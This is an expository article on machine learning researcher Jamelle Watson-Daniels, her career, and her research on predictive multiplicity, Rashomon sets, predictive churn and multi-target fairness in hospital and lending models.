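# Jamelle Watson-Daniels: career and research on predictive multiplicity

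## Education, doctoral training and career

Jamelle Watson-Daniels is a machine learning researcher at Meta who studies the reliability and fairness of predictive models. She trained as a physicist before completing a PhD in applied mathematics at Harvard in 2024. Her best-known work concerns predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that perform almost equally well give the same person different predictions. She has also written about race in fairness research and, since joining Meta, about large language models. She was previously Director of Research at Data for Black Lives, an activist organisation.

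### Predictive multiplicity

Suppose a lender trains two models on the records of 1,000 past borrowers to predict who will default. Each model is right about 900 of them, so the two are equally accurate, but they can be wrong about different people. If they share 60 errors, each is wrong about 40 borrowers whom the other gets right, so their predictions differ for 80 people. Now suppose the first model predicts that a new applicant will repay, and the second predicts that she will default. The lender uses only one model, perhaps because the training software happened to return it, and that choice determines whether she gets the loan.

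Two yes-or-no models that each err on 10% of people can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of people, depending on how much their errors overlap. In her doctoral dissertation, *The Roads Not Taken* (2024), Watson-Daniels writes that if an applicant's prediction changes from one good model to another, a refusal "may be considered arbitrary and hard to justify".

To study the problem across more than two models, researchers need a baseline model and a rule for which other models count as "almost equally good". The baseline is the best-performing model that ordinary training finds, usually the one with the lowest average error on the training data. The Rashomon set is all the models in a chosen family whose performance is within a set tolerance of the baseline's. If the baseline is wrong about 10% of borrowers and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family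 that is wrong about 11% or fewer. A wider tolerance lets in more models, so the number of people with at least one conflicting prediction can only rise or stay the same, and a count of conflicts is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance.

The name comes from the 1950 Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which characters give contradictory reports of the same incident. The statistician Leo Breiman used it in 2001 for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. As Watson-Daniels summarises it, Breiman worried that an analyst who uses one such model to explain how the data came about is ignoring others that fit just as well and may support a different explanation. In 2020, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun shifted the focus from analysts' conclusions to the people affected by the predictions. They defined predictive multiplicity as the prevalence of conflicting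 predictions across competing models, and proposed two ways to measure it for yes-or-no predictions. Ustun later became one of Watson-Daniels's two doctoral advisers, and her first paper on the subject extends those measures to models that output a probability.

Other researchers have since explored how a developer may be able to choose a simpler or fairer model from the Rashomon set with little loss in performance. Lesia Semenova and colleagues, for example, look for simpler and more interpretable models in the set. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman study arbitrariness in algorithms that effectively control people's access to things. Watson-Daniels draws on both lines of work. Most of her dissertation measures how much models' predictions conflict, but one chapter uses the freedom to choose among good models to change who receives a scarce resource.

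Watson-Daniels measures conflicts for the sake of accountability. An established line of fairness research, on recourse, examines what a rejected applicant could change about herself to get a different answer. Watson-Daniels asks instead what the developer could have done differently. She compares the developer to a traveller choosing between two roads that take equally long, a comparison that gives her dissertation its title. The traveller must choose for some reason other than speed, such as a petrol station on the way or a dislike of motorways, and an outsider can judge the choice only by knowing that the second road existed.

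She also has practical uses in mind. A clinic could take a second look at patients whose predictions change across the Rashomon set, and a lender could decline to predict in such cases or pass them to a person. This help is modest, because a doctor who learns that two good models disagree about a patient still does not know which is right, only that the patient needs a closer look. The clinic can learn this only if someone has trained or searched for alternative models, which developers ordinarily have no reason to do.

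### Physics and Data for Black Lives

Watson-Daniels earned a Bachelor of Science in physics and a Bachelor of Arts in Africana Studies, the study of Africa and its diaspora, at Brown University. She received both degrees in 2016, according to her biography at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. She earned them through a five-year combined programme, according to a Data for Black Lives profile from her years as a doctoral student. She also gave a commencement oration that year and won a Brown award for the preparation of her physics thesis, according to a copy of her personal website.

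Her earliest papers are in experimental particle physics. The same copy of her website lists four from 2017 and 2018 on the tracker of CMS, one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The tracker has layers of silicon sensors around the point where protons collide. A charged particle leaves a small electrical signal in each layer it crosses, and physicists use these signals to reconstruct its path. Planned upgrades to the collider will produce many more collisions, which will increase radiation damage to the silicon and generate far more data than anyone can store.

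The papers deal with parts of that engineering problem. One concerns how thin silicon sensors behave after irradiation, another a type of silicon strip sensor for the new tracker, and a third the use of lasers to check whether the existing tracker keeps its shape. The fourth reports a beam test of modules that can distinguish particles by their momentum across the beam. The detector's magnetic field bends the paths of particles with lower momentum more sharply than those with higher momentum, which allows the electronics to discard the less interesting ones early. Detector papers like these usually have very long author lists, and the titles indicate her field more clearly than her own contribution. A fifth physics paper, from 2019, covers an unrelated subject, the use of magnetism to help carry particles through the nose into the brains of rodents.

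Watson-Daniels also worked on data and racial justice. Data for Black Lives lists her as a former Director of Research and describes its mission as the use of data for protest, accountability and collective action. Its profile gives no dates for the post but calls her both a former director and a PhD candidate, so she had left the post before she finished at Harvard in spring 2024. According to the profile, she believes that power over algorithms, from conception to deployment, should move from a few technology companies to the people fighting for liberation. A Brown University biography from the same period describes her community work supporting data literacy and data storytelling. In 2022, during her doctorate, she published a study with Anjalie Field and colleagues of the emotions in tweets about Black Lives Matter.

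### The doctorate at Harvard

Watson-Daniels began her PhD in Harvard's applied physics programme in 2018, with Marko Loncar as her adviser. In her dissertation's acknowledgments, she credits Loncar with encouraging her to follow her instinct and switch to machine learning. She was by then getting to know the literature on algorithmic fairness, and Yiling Chen, another Harvard professor, guided her through the change of field. She received her doctorate in applied mathematics.

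David Parkes became her main adviser at Harvard. Her co-adviser was Berk Ustun of the University of California, San Diego, who helped to define predictive multiplicity in 2020. Both men co-authored the same two of the three papers that make up her dissertation. She thanks Parkes for his example of rigour and integrity and for his commitment to students. From Ustun, she describes learning how to write a research paper from start to finish, over sessions that ran from hours into weeks, with constant pressure to think about the larger story of the work.

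Parkes, Ustun, Alexandra Chouldechova and Ariel Procaccia examined Watson-Daniels's dissertation. All but Procaccia had co-written parts of it, which is not unusual in a field where students build dissertations out of joint papers and their advisers sit on the committee. Chouldechova was also a mentor, and Watson-Daniels writes that Chouldechova's command of mathematics greatly improved her work. Chouldechova and Procaccia both read the chapters closely several times and sent back suggestions.

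Two national fellowships supported Watson-Daniels's graduate study. According to Brown University, she was a Ford Foundation predoctoral fellow and a graduate research fellow of the US National Science Foundation. The copy of her website dates the awards to 2019 and 2020. She was also a resident tutor for three years at Lowell House, a Harvard undergraduate residence.

The Knight First Amendment Institute confirms that she held research internships at Microsoft Research and Google, and the website copy gives the dates and teams. In summer 2022 she joined Microsoft's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. The following year she published a paper with Solon Barocas, Jake Hofman and Chouldechova on how the choice of what to predict affects who benefits. In summer 2023 she interned with Google's Core ML team, and late that year she presented a workshop paper on how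 predictions change when a company updates a model. Towards the end of her doctorate she was a visiting researcher with Srijan Kumar's group at Georgia Tech. She, Kumar and others wrote a 2024 paper on language models that also process images.

### The dissertation

Harvard's examiners approved Watson-Daniels's dissertation, *The Roads Not Taken: Model Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, on April 19, 2024. Each of its three main chapters is based on a paper. Each covers a different decision by the model's developer and identifies the people whose results depend on it.

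In the first of these chapters, on the choice of model, Watson-Daniels develops methods to measure how much one person's estimated risk, such as a 30% chance of default, can vary across the models in the Rashomon set. The paper behind the chapter, written with Parkes and Ustun, appeared in 2023 at AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence.

The next chapter deals with limited resources, such as a fixed number of places in a hospital's care programme. The hospital has to rank its patients, so a change of model matters to a patient only if it moves her above or below the cut-off. The hospital must also decide what the model should predict, such as healthcare costs or the number of illnesses. Watson-Daniels calls the effect of this choice multi-target multiplicity. The chapter is the Microsoft Research paper, which she presented in 2023 at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and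 accountability in computing.

The last of the three concerns the decision to retrain a model. Developers of consumer products regularly update their models with fresh data, so a person refused a loan in March might have got it in April. Engineers call such changes in predictions predictive churn. Watson-Daniels asks whether the people whose predictions change in an update are the same people about whom equally good models already disagreed. Her co-authors include Calmon and Ustun, two of the three researchers who defined predictive multiplicity in 2020. This was still a working paper at the time of the dissertation.

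The Rashomon set is not quite the same object in every chapter. The first two chapters use fairly simple models, so Watson-Daniels can use mathematical optimisation to search for a good model that changes a given person's result. The churn chapter deals mostly with deep neural networks, which are far too complex for such a search, so she trains the same network many times from different random starting points and treats the resulting models as the set. This is closer to what engineers actually do. A sample of trained networks can reveal that two good models disagree about someone, but it can't rule out disagreement, because a good model that nobody trained may give a different result. Counts of conflicts from the deep-learning experiments are therefore best read as minimums, and they are not directly comparable with those from the earlier chapters.

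### At Meta

After Harvard, Watson-Daniels joined FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives her title at FAIR as research scientist. Her publications have since moved towards language models and online discussion, and she often writes with her Meta colleague Maximilian Nickel.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, lists her as a contributor and is the most recent dated record of her work at the company. Muse Spark is a large language model that runs the Meta AI assistant, and the report covers Meta's pre-release tests of it, including tests for help with chemical and biological weapons and for flattery of users. The report gives roles for the lead contributors but not for the longer list of names that includes Watson-Daniels, so her part in the work is unclear. She may have contributed to a section on the diversity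 of the model's responses, since the report cites a 2025 paper she co-wrote on language models that give too-similar answers.

The copy of Watson-Daniels's website gives her current position as research scientist at FAIR. Its text dates from late April 2026 at the earliest, because it lists the Muse Spark report among her publications. The teams credited with that report belong to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that built Muse Spark, but the website suggests that she had not changed groups.

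## Measuring disagreement between equally accurate models

Marx, Calmon and Ustun's measures count only changed yes-or-no answers. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extended them to probabilities. A lender, for instance, may use a borrower's estimated risk to set her interest rate as well as to approve her loan, so the estimate matters to her even when the approval decision stays the same. In the paper's opening example, two models perform almost equally well and give the same yes-or-no answers, but one estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%.

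### The formulas

Let h(x) be the risk that model h gives a person with characteristics x, and let h₀ be the baseline model. M(h) is the model's error on some measure of performance, so lower is better. For a family of models H and an error tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R = { h ∈ H : M(h) ≤ M(h₀) + ε }

The viable prediction range for person i runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any model in the set gives her:

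Vᵢ = [ minₕ h(xᵢ), maxₕ h(xᵢ) ], over all h ∈ R

A risk estimate conflicts with the baseline's if the two differ by at least the deviation threshold δ. For a sample of n people, the two summary measures are

Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ maxₕ |h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ ]

Discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ |h(xᵢ) − h₀(xᵢ)| ≥ δ ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in where they take the maximum, so ambiguity can use a different model for each person, while discrepancy must use the same model for everyone.

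Suppose the Rashomon set for five people contains two models besides the baseline. One changes the estimates for persons 1 and 2 by at least δ, and the other does the same for persons 2 and 3. Three of the five people have a conflicting estimate under some model, so ambiguity is 60%. No single model changes more than two people's estimates by that much, so discrepancy is 40%. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy. If a clinic declined to predict for every patient with a conflicting estimate, ambiguity would be the share of patients left without a prediction.

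The right threshold depends on the decision. In her dissertation, Watson-Daniels gives the example of a stroke-risk score. One guideline recommends blood thinners at 2.9% or higher and leaves the choice open between 0.3% and 2.8%. A shift of one percentage point could change the treatment, so a threshold of 20 points would be useless. She suggests basing the tolerance on the uncertainty in the baseline's performance, which a developer can estimate by resampling the data.

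### How to compute them

The Rashomon set usually contains infinitely many models, so nobody can check them one by one. Watson-Daniels and colleagues search it by optimisation. They use logistic regression models, which multiply each characteristic by a weight, add up the products and convert the total into a probability.

To compute ambiguity, they pick one person and one target risk, such as 60%. They retrain the model to achieve the lowest possible loss (its average penalty for inaccurate probabilities) while keeping this person's risk at or above 60%, or at or below 60% if the baseline model's estimate is higher than that. They repeat this for every person in the data with 11 targets from 1% to 99%, which produces 55,000 models for 5,000 people. They keep only the models within the tolerance and check how far each person's estimates from these models differ from the baseline estimate.

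This method can give the exact ambiguity when the tolerance applies to the loss. Because the loss is convex, with no false low points to trap the software, retraining finds the best model that meets the condition. If even that model's loss is too high, no model in the family can move the person's estimate that far within the tolerance. But the result is exact only if the targets include each person's baseline estimate plus and minus δ, and the experiments used fixed targets of 1%, 10%, 20% and so on. With a threshold of 20 points, a patient at 33% should be tested at 13% and 53%, but the nearest targets far enough away are 10% and 60%. The search can miss her, so the published ambiguity figures may be too low.

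Discrepancy is harder to compute because it requires finding one model that changes the predicted risk of as many people as possible. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. A variable for each person equals 1 if their risk changes by at least δ and 0 otherwise, and the solver maximises the number of 1s while keeping the loss within the tolerance. Because the limit on the loss is curved, the algorithm approximates it with straight-line constraints, adding a new one to rule out any model the solver finds whose loss is too high. The final answer is still exact for the loss itself.

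Both methods give only lower bounds if the tolerance applies to a performance measure other than loss. One such measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher risk than a random negative one. The retraining minimises loss rather than AUC error, so it can miss models with a good AUC. The methods are also limited to linear models with convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

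### What produces conflicts

Watson-Daniels and colleagues first used artificial data, with a tolerance of 5% and a threshold of 20 points. Ambiguity rose from 1% to 21% as they made the positive and negative cases harder to separate. Outliers near the boundary between yes and no were more prone to conflicts than outliers far from it.

They also generated data in which a majority and a minority followed different patterns, so a model had to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other. With ten majority members for every minority member, overall ambiguity was only 7%, but it was substantially higher in the minority. A small group contributes little to the average loss, so a model can change the estimates for many of the group's members and still stay within the tolerance.

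The researchers then tested seven real datasets. The table gives results for three of them at a threshold of 20 points, including the dissertation's figures at other tolerances.

| Task | People | Ambiguity, ε = 0.5% | Ambiguity, ε = 1% | Ambiguity, ε = 2% | Discrepancy, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on a mammogram | 961 | 10.5% | 35.3% | 77.1% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 1,537 | 78.4% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.2% |
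| Rearrest | 5,380 | 16.3% | 51.4% | 100% | 5.4% |

The tolerance here is added to the baseline model's loss. The mammography baseline has a loss of 0.471, so a tolerance of 1% admits models with a loss of up to 0.481. Small changes in tolerance can greatly affect ambiguity. At 2%, every person in the rearrest data has a conflicting estimate, so ambiguity no longer distinguishes one person from another. Ambiguity also depends on how performance is measured. In the mammography data, it is 35% for models within 0.01 of the baseline's loss but 45% for models within half a percentage point of its AUC.

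Ambiguity and discrepancy can differ widely, as they do in the sleep apnea results. For almost every patient, some good model changes her predicted risk by at least 20 points, but no single good model does this to more than about 18 of the 1,537 patients. Many of the conflicts come from models that the researchers trained specifically to change one patient's prediction, and ordinary training might never produce such models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes the related argument that conflicts depend on how much good models' predictions overlap, not just on how many such models exist, and may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. Ambiguity is still the right measure for a patient who asks whether the developer could have given her a different result, but it is a poor guide to how many results would change if the developer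 switched models.

Conflicts were common among people with a baseline risk near 50% and among those with unusual records. At a tolerance of 1%, 92% of mammography patients with a unique record had a conflicting estimate, compared with 8% of those whose record had more than 20 duplicates.

Ambiguity also varied by race and ethnicity in the rearrest data. At a tolerance of 1%, it was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. Neither the paper nor the dissertation gives the size of each group. But if these three groups made up the whole dataset, the overall ambiguity of 51.4% would mean that between 5% and 21% of the people in it, or roughly 260 to 1,130, were Hispanic. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce so large a gap in a group of that size. The dataset may include other groups, though, and the Hispanic group could then be smaller. The figures also don't show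 whether the alternative models would raise or lower Hispanic people's estimated risk.

### Predictions that change after an update

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a developer can use the Rashomon set to anticipate predictive churn. It returns to yes-or-no predictions and measures churn as the share of people for whom two models' predictions differ.

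An update can raise accuracy and still change many answers. If the old model is right about 90% of people and the new one about 91%, they differ on just 1% when the new model errs only where the old one did, but on 19% (10% plus 9%) when their errors never overlap. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, which gives the bound

churn(h₁, h₂) ≤ error(h₁) + error(h₂)

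If the tolerance ε applies to the error rate, a model in the Rashomon set has an error rate at most ε above the baseline's. Its churn against the baseline is therefore at most 2 × error(h₀) + ε. For a baseline with a 10% error rate and a tolerance of one percentage point, this limit is 21%.

The paper also states a theorem that limits churn between the Rashomon sets before and after an update to only 2ε more than an earlier bound on churn between the two baselines. However, the proof treats churn as the difference between two models' average losses. Two models can have the same average loss and still disagree about many people, so the proof limits the change in performance rather than the number of changed predictions.

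Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained small neural networks on census income, credit card default and mortgage data. They trained each network from five random starting points and counted a person as ambiguous if any two of the models made different predictions for that person. To simulate a large update, they compared a model trained on half the data with one trained on all of it, and for a small update they trained the first model on 95% of the data. They also tested an "uncertainty-aware" network, which accounts for how far a new case is from the training data.

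The table combines the results with figures from Watson-Daniels's dissertation, which adds the mammography data. "Overlap" is the share of changed predictions that belonged to people already identified as ambiguous using the Rashomon set.

| Data and network | Ambiguity | Churn, large update | Churn, small update | Overlap, large update | Overlap, small update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, standard | 4.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 58% | 73% |
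| Credit, standard | 5.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 47% | 85% |
| Mortgages, standard | 2.1% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 68% | 78% |
| Mammography, standard | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 20% | 50% |
| Census income, uncertainty-aware | 12% | 7.4% | 4.1% | 64% | 91% |
| Credit, uncertainty-aware | 10% | 6.7% | 5% | 67% | 81% |
| Mortgages, uncertainty-aware | 14% | 12% | 6% | 44% | 81% |
| Mammography, uncertainty-aware | 4.7% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 73% | 100% |

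On the paper's three datasets, the Rashomon set marked as ambiguous 73–91% of the people whose predictions changed after small updates, but only 44–68% after large ones. This is far better than chance, since the set marked at most 14% of all people as ambiguous. However, many of the people it marked kept the same prediction. For the standard census network, these averages imply that fewer than half of the marked people's predictions changed after the small update.

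Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that ambiguity tends to be larger than churn. That holds for the uncertainty-aware networks, but for standard networks under large updates it fails on two of the paper's three datasets, and on mammography as well. The comparison is also biased toward higher ambiguity, because ambiguity counts disagreement among five models while churn compares only two.

Other results in the dissertation cast doubt on using ambiguity to predict churn. Watson-Daniels trained a simple classifier to predict whose results would change, and information about ambiguity made little difference to its accuracy. She also averaged the predictions of several networks, a common way to make them more stable. For standard networks, averaging cut both ambiguity and churn to 0.5% or less. For uncertainty-aware networks, it cut ambiguity to zero on all four datasets, but large updates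 still changed 2–4.6% of predictions, which a developer could not have anticipated from ambiguity alone.

A developer can't expect to reduce churn by replacing her current model with another random one from the same training process. Before she compares them, both are random draws from the same distribution, so they have the same expected churn against any fixed future model. One may be closer to the next version, but she can't know which without information about that version. This does not apply to a model she chooses deliberately for some relevant property.

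### Can disagreeing models be reconciled?

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue that when two equally accurate models disagree widely, a developer can use the disagreement to improve at least one of them. For example, among the people to whom model A gives a much lower risk of default than model B does, A's estimates might average 30% and B's 50%, while 48% actually defaulted. The developer raises A's estimates for the whole group by 18 points, which makes A more accurate. She then looks for another large group on which the models disagree and repeats the process. Each correction reduces one model's error by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

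This does not contradict Watson-Daniels's measurements, because she compares models within a fixed family. If that family is logistic regression, a model with an added correction for one group falls outside it. Roth and colleagues attribute predictive multiplicity to such restrictions. A hospital that wants a simple scoring formula may have good reason to keep the restriction, and would then still face the conflicts Watson-Daniels measures.

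The procedure guarantees that the models agree, but not that they are right. Roth and colleagues note that no record of past weather could distinguish a world with a 50% chance of rain every day from one in which each day's weather was randomly fixed in advance. They also consider Kasey, a hypothetical person among the 1% about whom the reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about the other 99% is no comfort to Kasey. They answer that such cases are rare enough for an institution to send them to a panel of experts or give the person the benefit of the doubt. Watson-Daniels also suggests human review for people with conflicting predictions, but an ambiguity of 95.8% would make that impractical.

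*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on five datasets. Tolbert, who helped devise it, was a co-author. In 4,517 runs, the procedure always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases, and accuracy generally improved.

The procedure handles two models at a time, so a developer with more than two has to choose an order. On census income data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On rearrest data, ambiguity and discrepancy among the reconciled models could differ by more than 0.1 between orders. The developer therefore still makes a somewhat arbitrary choice, though usually among models that agree much more than before. Behzad and colleagues found that averaging the models' predictions sometimes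 gave a lower error.

### Newer measures

Recent papers extend the measures to other sources of disagreement. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) estimate how much a model's predictions could have changed if the training outcomes had turned out differently. For example, a borrower with a 30% risk of default either defaults or doesn't, and the data record only the result that occurred. A developer who compared only models trained on the same outcomes could miss this uncertainty.

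*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) measures how much equally valid models agree about each patient. It treats disagreement partly as a way to detect bias and errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Ambiguity and discrepancy also do not measure whether models disagree about similar people. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) addresses this by comparing models' predictions for a case and its near neighbours. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) introduces "local discrepancy" for a similar purpose. It also uses the range of predicted probabilities, for which it cites the paper by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun.

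*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) adapts the viable prediction range, ambiguity and discrepancy to forecasts over time. Its version of discrepancy compares good models with each other in pairs, so it captures the disagreement between two models that deviate from a baseline in opposite directions. It also compares whole forecast paths, because two models can be equally accurate overall and still predict different courses of events.

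## Choosing what to predict, and the treatment of race in fairness research

Ambiguity and discrepancy measure multiplicity for a fixed target variable, but developers often have to choose the target. A lender that wants to predict default must decide how many months of missed payments count as default. An employer that wants good salespeople could predict applicants' sales or how well they would work with others. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues measure how much this choice affects who receives a scarce resource.

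### A hospital that predicted cost

Their main example is a hospital programme that offers extra care to patients with complex needs. The hospital automatically identified patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. The scores came from a commercial model that predicted healthcare costs, which may seem a reasonable stand-in for illness because sick patients tend to cost more.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the model rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

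The cause was unequal access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one struggles to get appointments and so costs her insurer $6,000 a year instead of $10,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank her lower. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the cost predictions were equally good for Black and White patients, so checking the model's accuracy by race could miss this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

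They then worked with the model's manufacturer on a replacement target that combined predicted cost with predicted illness. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. Watson-Daniels and her co-authors present a general method for combining targets in this way.

### Ranking people for a limited number of places

A programme with κ places gives them to the κ people with the highest predicted scores, the "top κ". Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a person flippable if some good model reverses the decision on whether to select her, and stable if every good model gives the same decision.

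With a single target, the good models are those in the Rashomon set. For linear regression, an optimisation program can find the best and worst rank that any model in the set gives each person. This is slow, so the researchers first use a bound on score gaps to rule out people who can never enter the top κ. For any model w in the set,

gap(i, j; w) ≤ gap(i, j; w₀) + √ε × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here gap(i, j; w) is person i's score minus person j's under model w, and w₀ is the baseline. The last term is the distance between the two people's characteristics, rescaled to simplify the algebra. The tolerance ε on total squared error limits how far a model's weights can move from the baseline's. If two people have similar characteristics, a small change in the weights affects their scores in similar ways, so the gap between them can't change much.

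Suppose a rival leads a patient by 0.20 under the baseline. With ε = 0.25 and a distance of 0.2 between them, the gap can shift by at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the rival leads by at least 0.10 under every model in the set. If the programme has 100 places and the patient has 100 such rivals, no model in the set will select her. If she has only 99, the bound doesn't settle her case. The researchers then try the model that gives her the highest possible score, and run the full program only if that model also fails to select her. They need the full program because the model that raises her score the most may also raise her rivals' scores.

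For several targets, Watson-Daniels and her co-authors use an index model, which is a weighted sum of separate predictions:

index score = α₁ × prediction₁ + α₂ × prediction₂ + … + αₖ × predictionₖ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the predictions must first be on a common scale. Putting all the weight on cost gives the hospital's original approach. Public agencies already use such sums. For example, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which ranks homeless people for housing services, adds up predictions of inpatient mental health care, jail booking and frequent emergency visits. In this setting, a person is flippable if two choices of weights give her different results.

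The paper also offers a shortcut for index models, but the shortcut can never rule anyone out. It allows the gap between two people to shift by the sum of their score differences on all the targets, and no rival's lead can be larger than that sum. A simpler test works, because a rival who scores higher on every target stays ahead under every set of weights. The full program still checks the undecided cases, so the flaw doesn't affect the paper's results.

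Another program finds the highest and lowest number of people from a given group who can be selected. It compares each member of the group with everyone else in the data and counts her as selected if fewer than κ people rank above her. It searches for the weights that make this count as large or as small as possible. A hospital could use this to see how much its choice of weights affects the number of Black patients selected, or to choose the weights that select the most.

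### Results on the hospital data

Because Obermeyer and his co-authors could not release the real patient records, they published a semi-synthetic version designed to resemble them. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used this version, so their figures may differ somewhat from those for the real hospital.

They trained separate models to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic illnesses. Each model selected the top 3% of patients. The share of selected patients who were Black differed by more than 10 percentage points between targets. The models differed by less than 5 points on most other outcomes, such as the selected patients' share of all costs. The hospital could therefore change the programme's racial composition considerably and still find expensive patients almost as well.

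The researchers next searched for the index model that selected the most Black patients, choosing the weights on one part of the data and testing them on another. The best weights were 0.05 for total cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for illness. This model is almost the same as predicting illness alone, and the paper shows its gain over that simpler option only in a chart, without a number. Most of the benefit probably comes from replacing cost with illness, which Obermeyer and his co-authors had already recommended.

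An index model can help more when the targets conflict. In another experiment, the researchers concentrated a protected group in middle age and created one target that favoured younger patients and another that favoured older ones. Neither target alone ranked the middle-aged highest, but a weighted average of the two did.

They also compared ambiguity within and across targets. Within one target, it levelled off at just above 1% for illness and slightly above 2% for total cost. Across the three targets, it was nearly 5%. They conclude that decisions can vary more with the choice of target than with the choice among good models for one target.

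However, these percentages have different denominators. The figures for one target are the share of selected patients who could lose their places, while the figure across targets is a share of all patients in the sample. If 10,000 patients compete for 300 places, 2% of those selected is 6 patients, while 5% of the sample is 500. This suggests an even wider difference than the researchers report, though the smaller figure leaves out patients who could gain a place.

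The comparison also depends on which models count as good. A model for one target must be nearly as accurate as the baseline, whereas the index weights can vary freely, so cost can receive all the weight. A hospital that had already rejected cost as a target would face less ambiguity. Ambiguity within one target would also exceed 1–2% if the tolerance were wide enough, because it would then admit a model that reverses the whole ranking.

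When the programme took the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were stable, meaning they got a place under every set of weights. Watson-Daniels and her co-authors argue that such decisions are not arbitrary and that a hospital can make them with more confidence. But if all three targets understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, such a patient could be very ill and still be excluded under every set of weights.

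### Choosing among equally accurate models

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe the benefits and dangers of having many good models. The main benefit is that a developer may be able to choose a fairer model without losing accuracy. They cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to a particular model. On this view, an applicant who loses out when a lender adopts a fairer, equally accurate model has no special complaint.

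A lender may be unable to justify a refusal by pointing to accuracy, because an equally accurate model might have approved the applicant. Black and colleagues suggest that developers write down their criteria in advance, such as a minimum accuracy and similar error rates across groups. If several models meet the criteria, the developer could take a majority vote among them or pick one at random, and record why.

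Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, reject the charge of arbitrariness. They consider a model arbitrary only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes, and every model in the Rashomon set does serve them. They accept that relying on one model can still be unfair, for example if many employers use it and it rejects the same person everywhere. The disagreement is partly about what "arbitrary" means. A rejected applicant may want to know why the lender chose this model over another, and the fact that both served the lender's purposes doesn't explain that choice.

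In the United States, the possibility of a fairer model also has legal consequences. A firm whose practice disadvantages a protected group can defend it by showing a business need. The plaintiff can then respond that another practice would meet the same need with less disparity, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains. If retraining a model often produces such an alternative, firms may have a duty to look for one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes this as an obligation that comes with the developer's freedom to choose. Sceptics object that the search might never end, because another model could always be fairer.

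*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for when a firm can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. After training each model, the firm calculates an upper limit on the improvement it can expect from one more. It stops when this limit falls below the cost of training a model divided by the value it places on each percentage point of reduction in the disparity. If a model costs $10 to train and each point is worth $1,000 to the firm, it stops once the limit is below 0.01 points. It can then show a court that further retraining was unlikely to help.

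They tested the rule on public data about lending, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points across retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, the expected improvement from training one more had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point in every case. Their datasets had only 3,000 records each, and they expect models trained on larger datasets to vary less.

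The rule covers only repetitions of the same training process. A hospital could retrain a model that predicts cost until it reached the rule's stopping point, and still miss the much larger improvement available from predicting illness. Hays and colleagues recognise that a firm may need to look elsewhere in the development process, and Watson-Daniels's results suggest that the target variable is a good place to start.

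Jain and colleagues are more pessimistic about what a search can achieve. They used the same semi-synthetic hospital data and counted patients as qualified if they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year. 32% of patients qualified, but there were places for only 25%. They generated good models in four ways and looked for the allocation with the smallest racial gap in illness. The selected Black patients still had 12–19% more chronic illnesses than the selected White patients. An allocation that picked the sickest patients first included just as many qualified patients and produced a 14% gap in the other direction. But it relied on knowing who would be ill the following year, which no hospital can know, so part of the shortfall comes from the limits of prediction.

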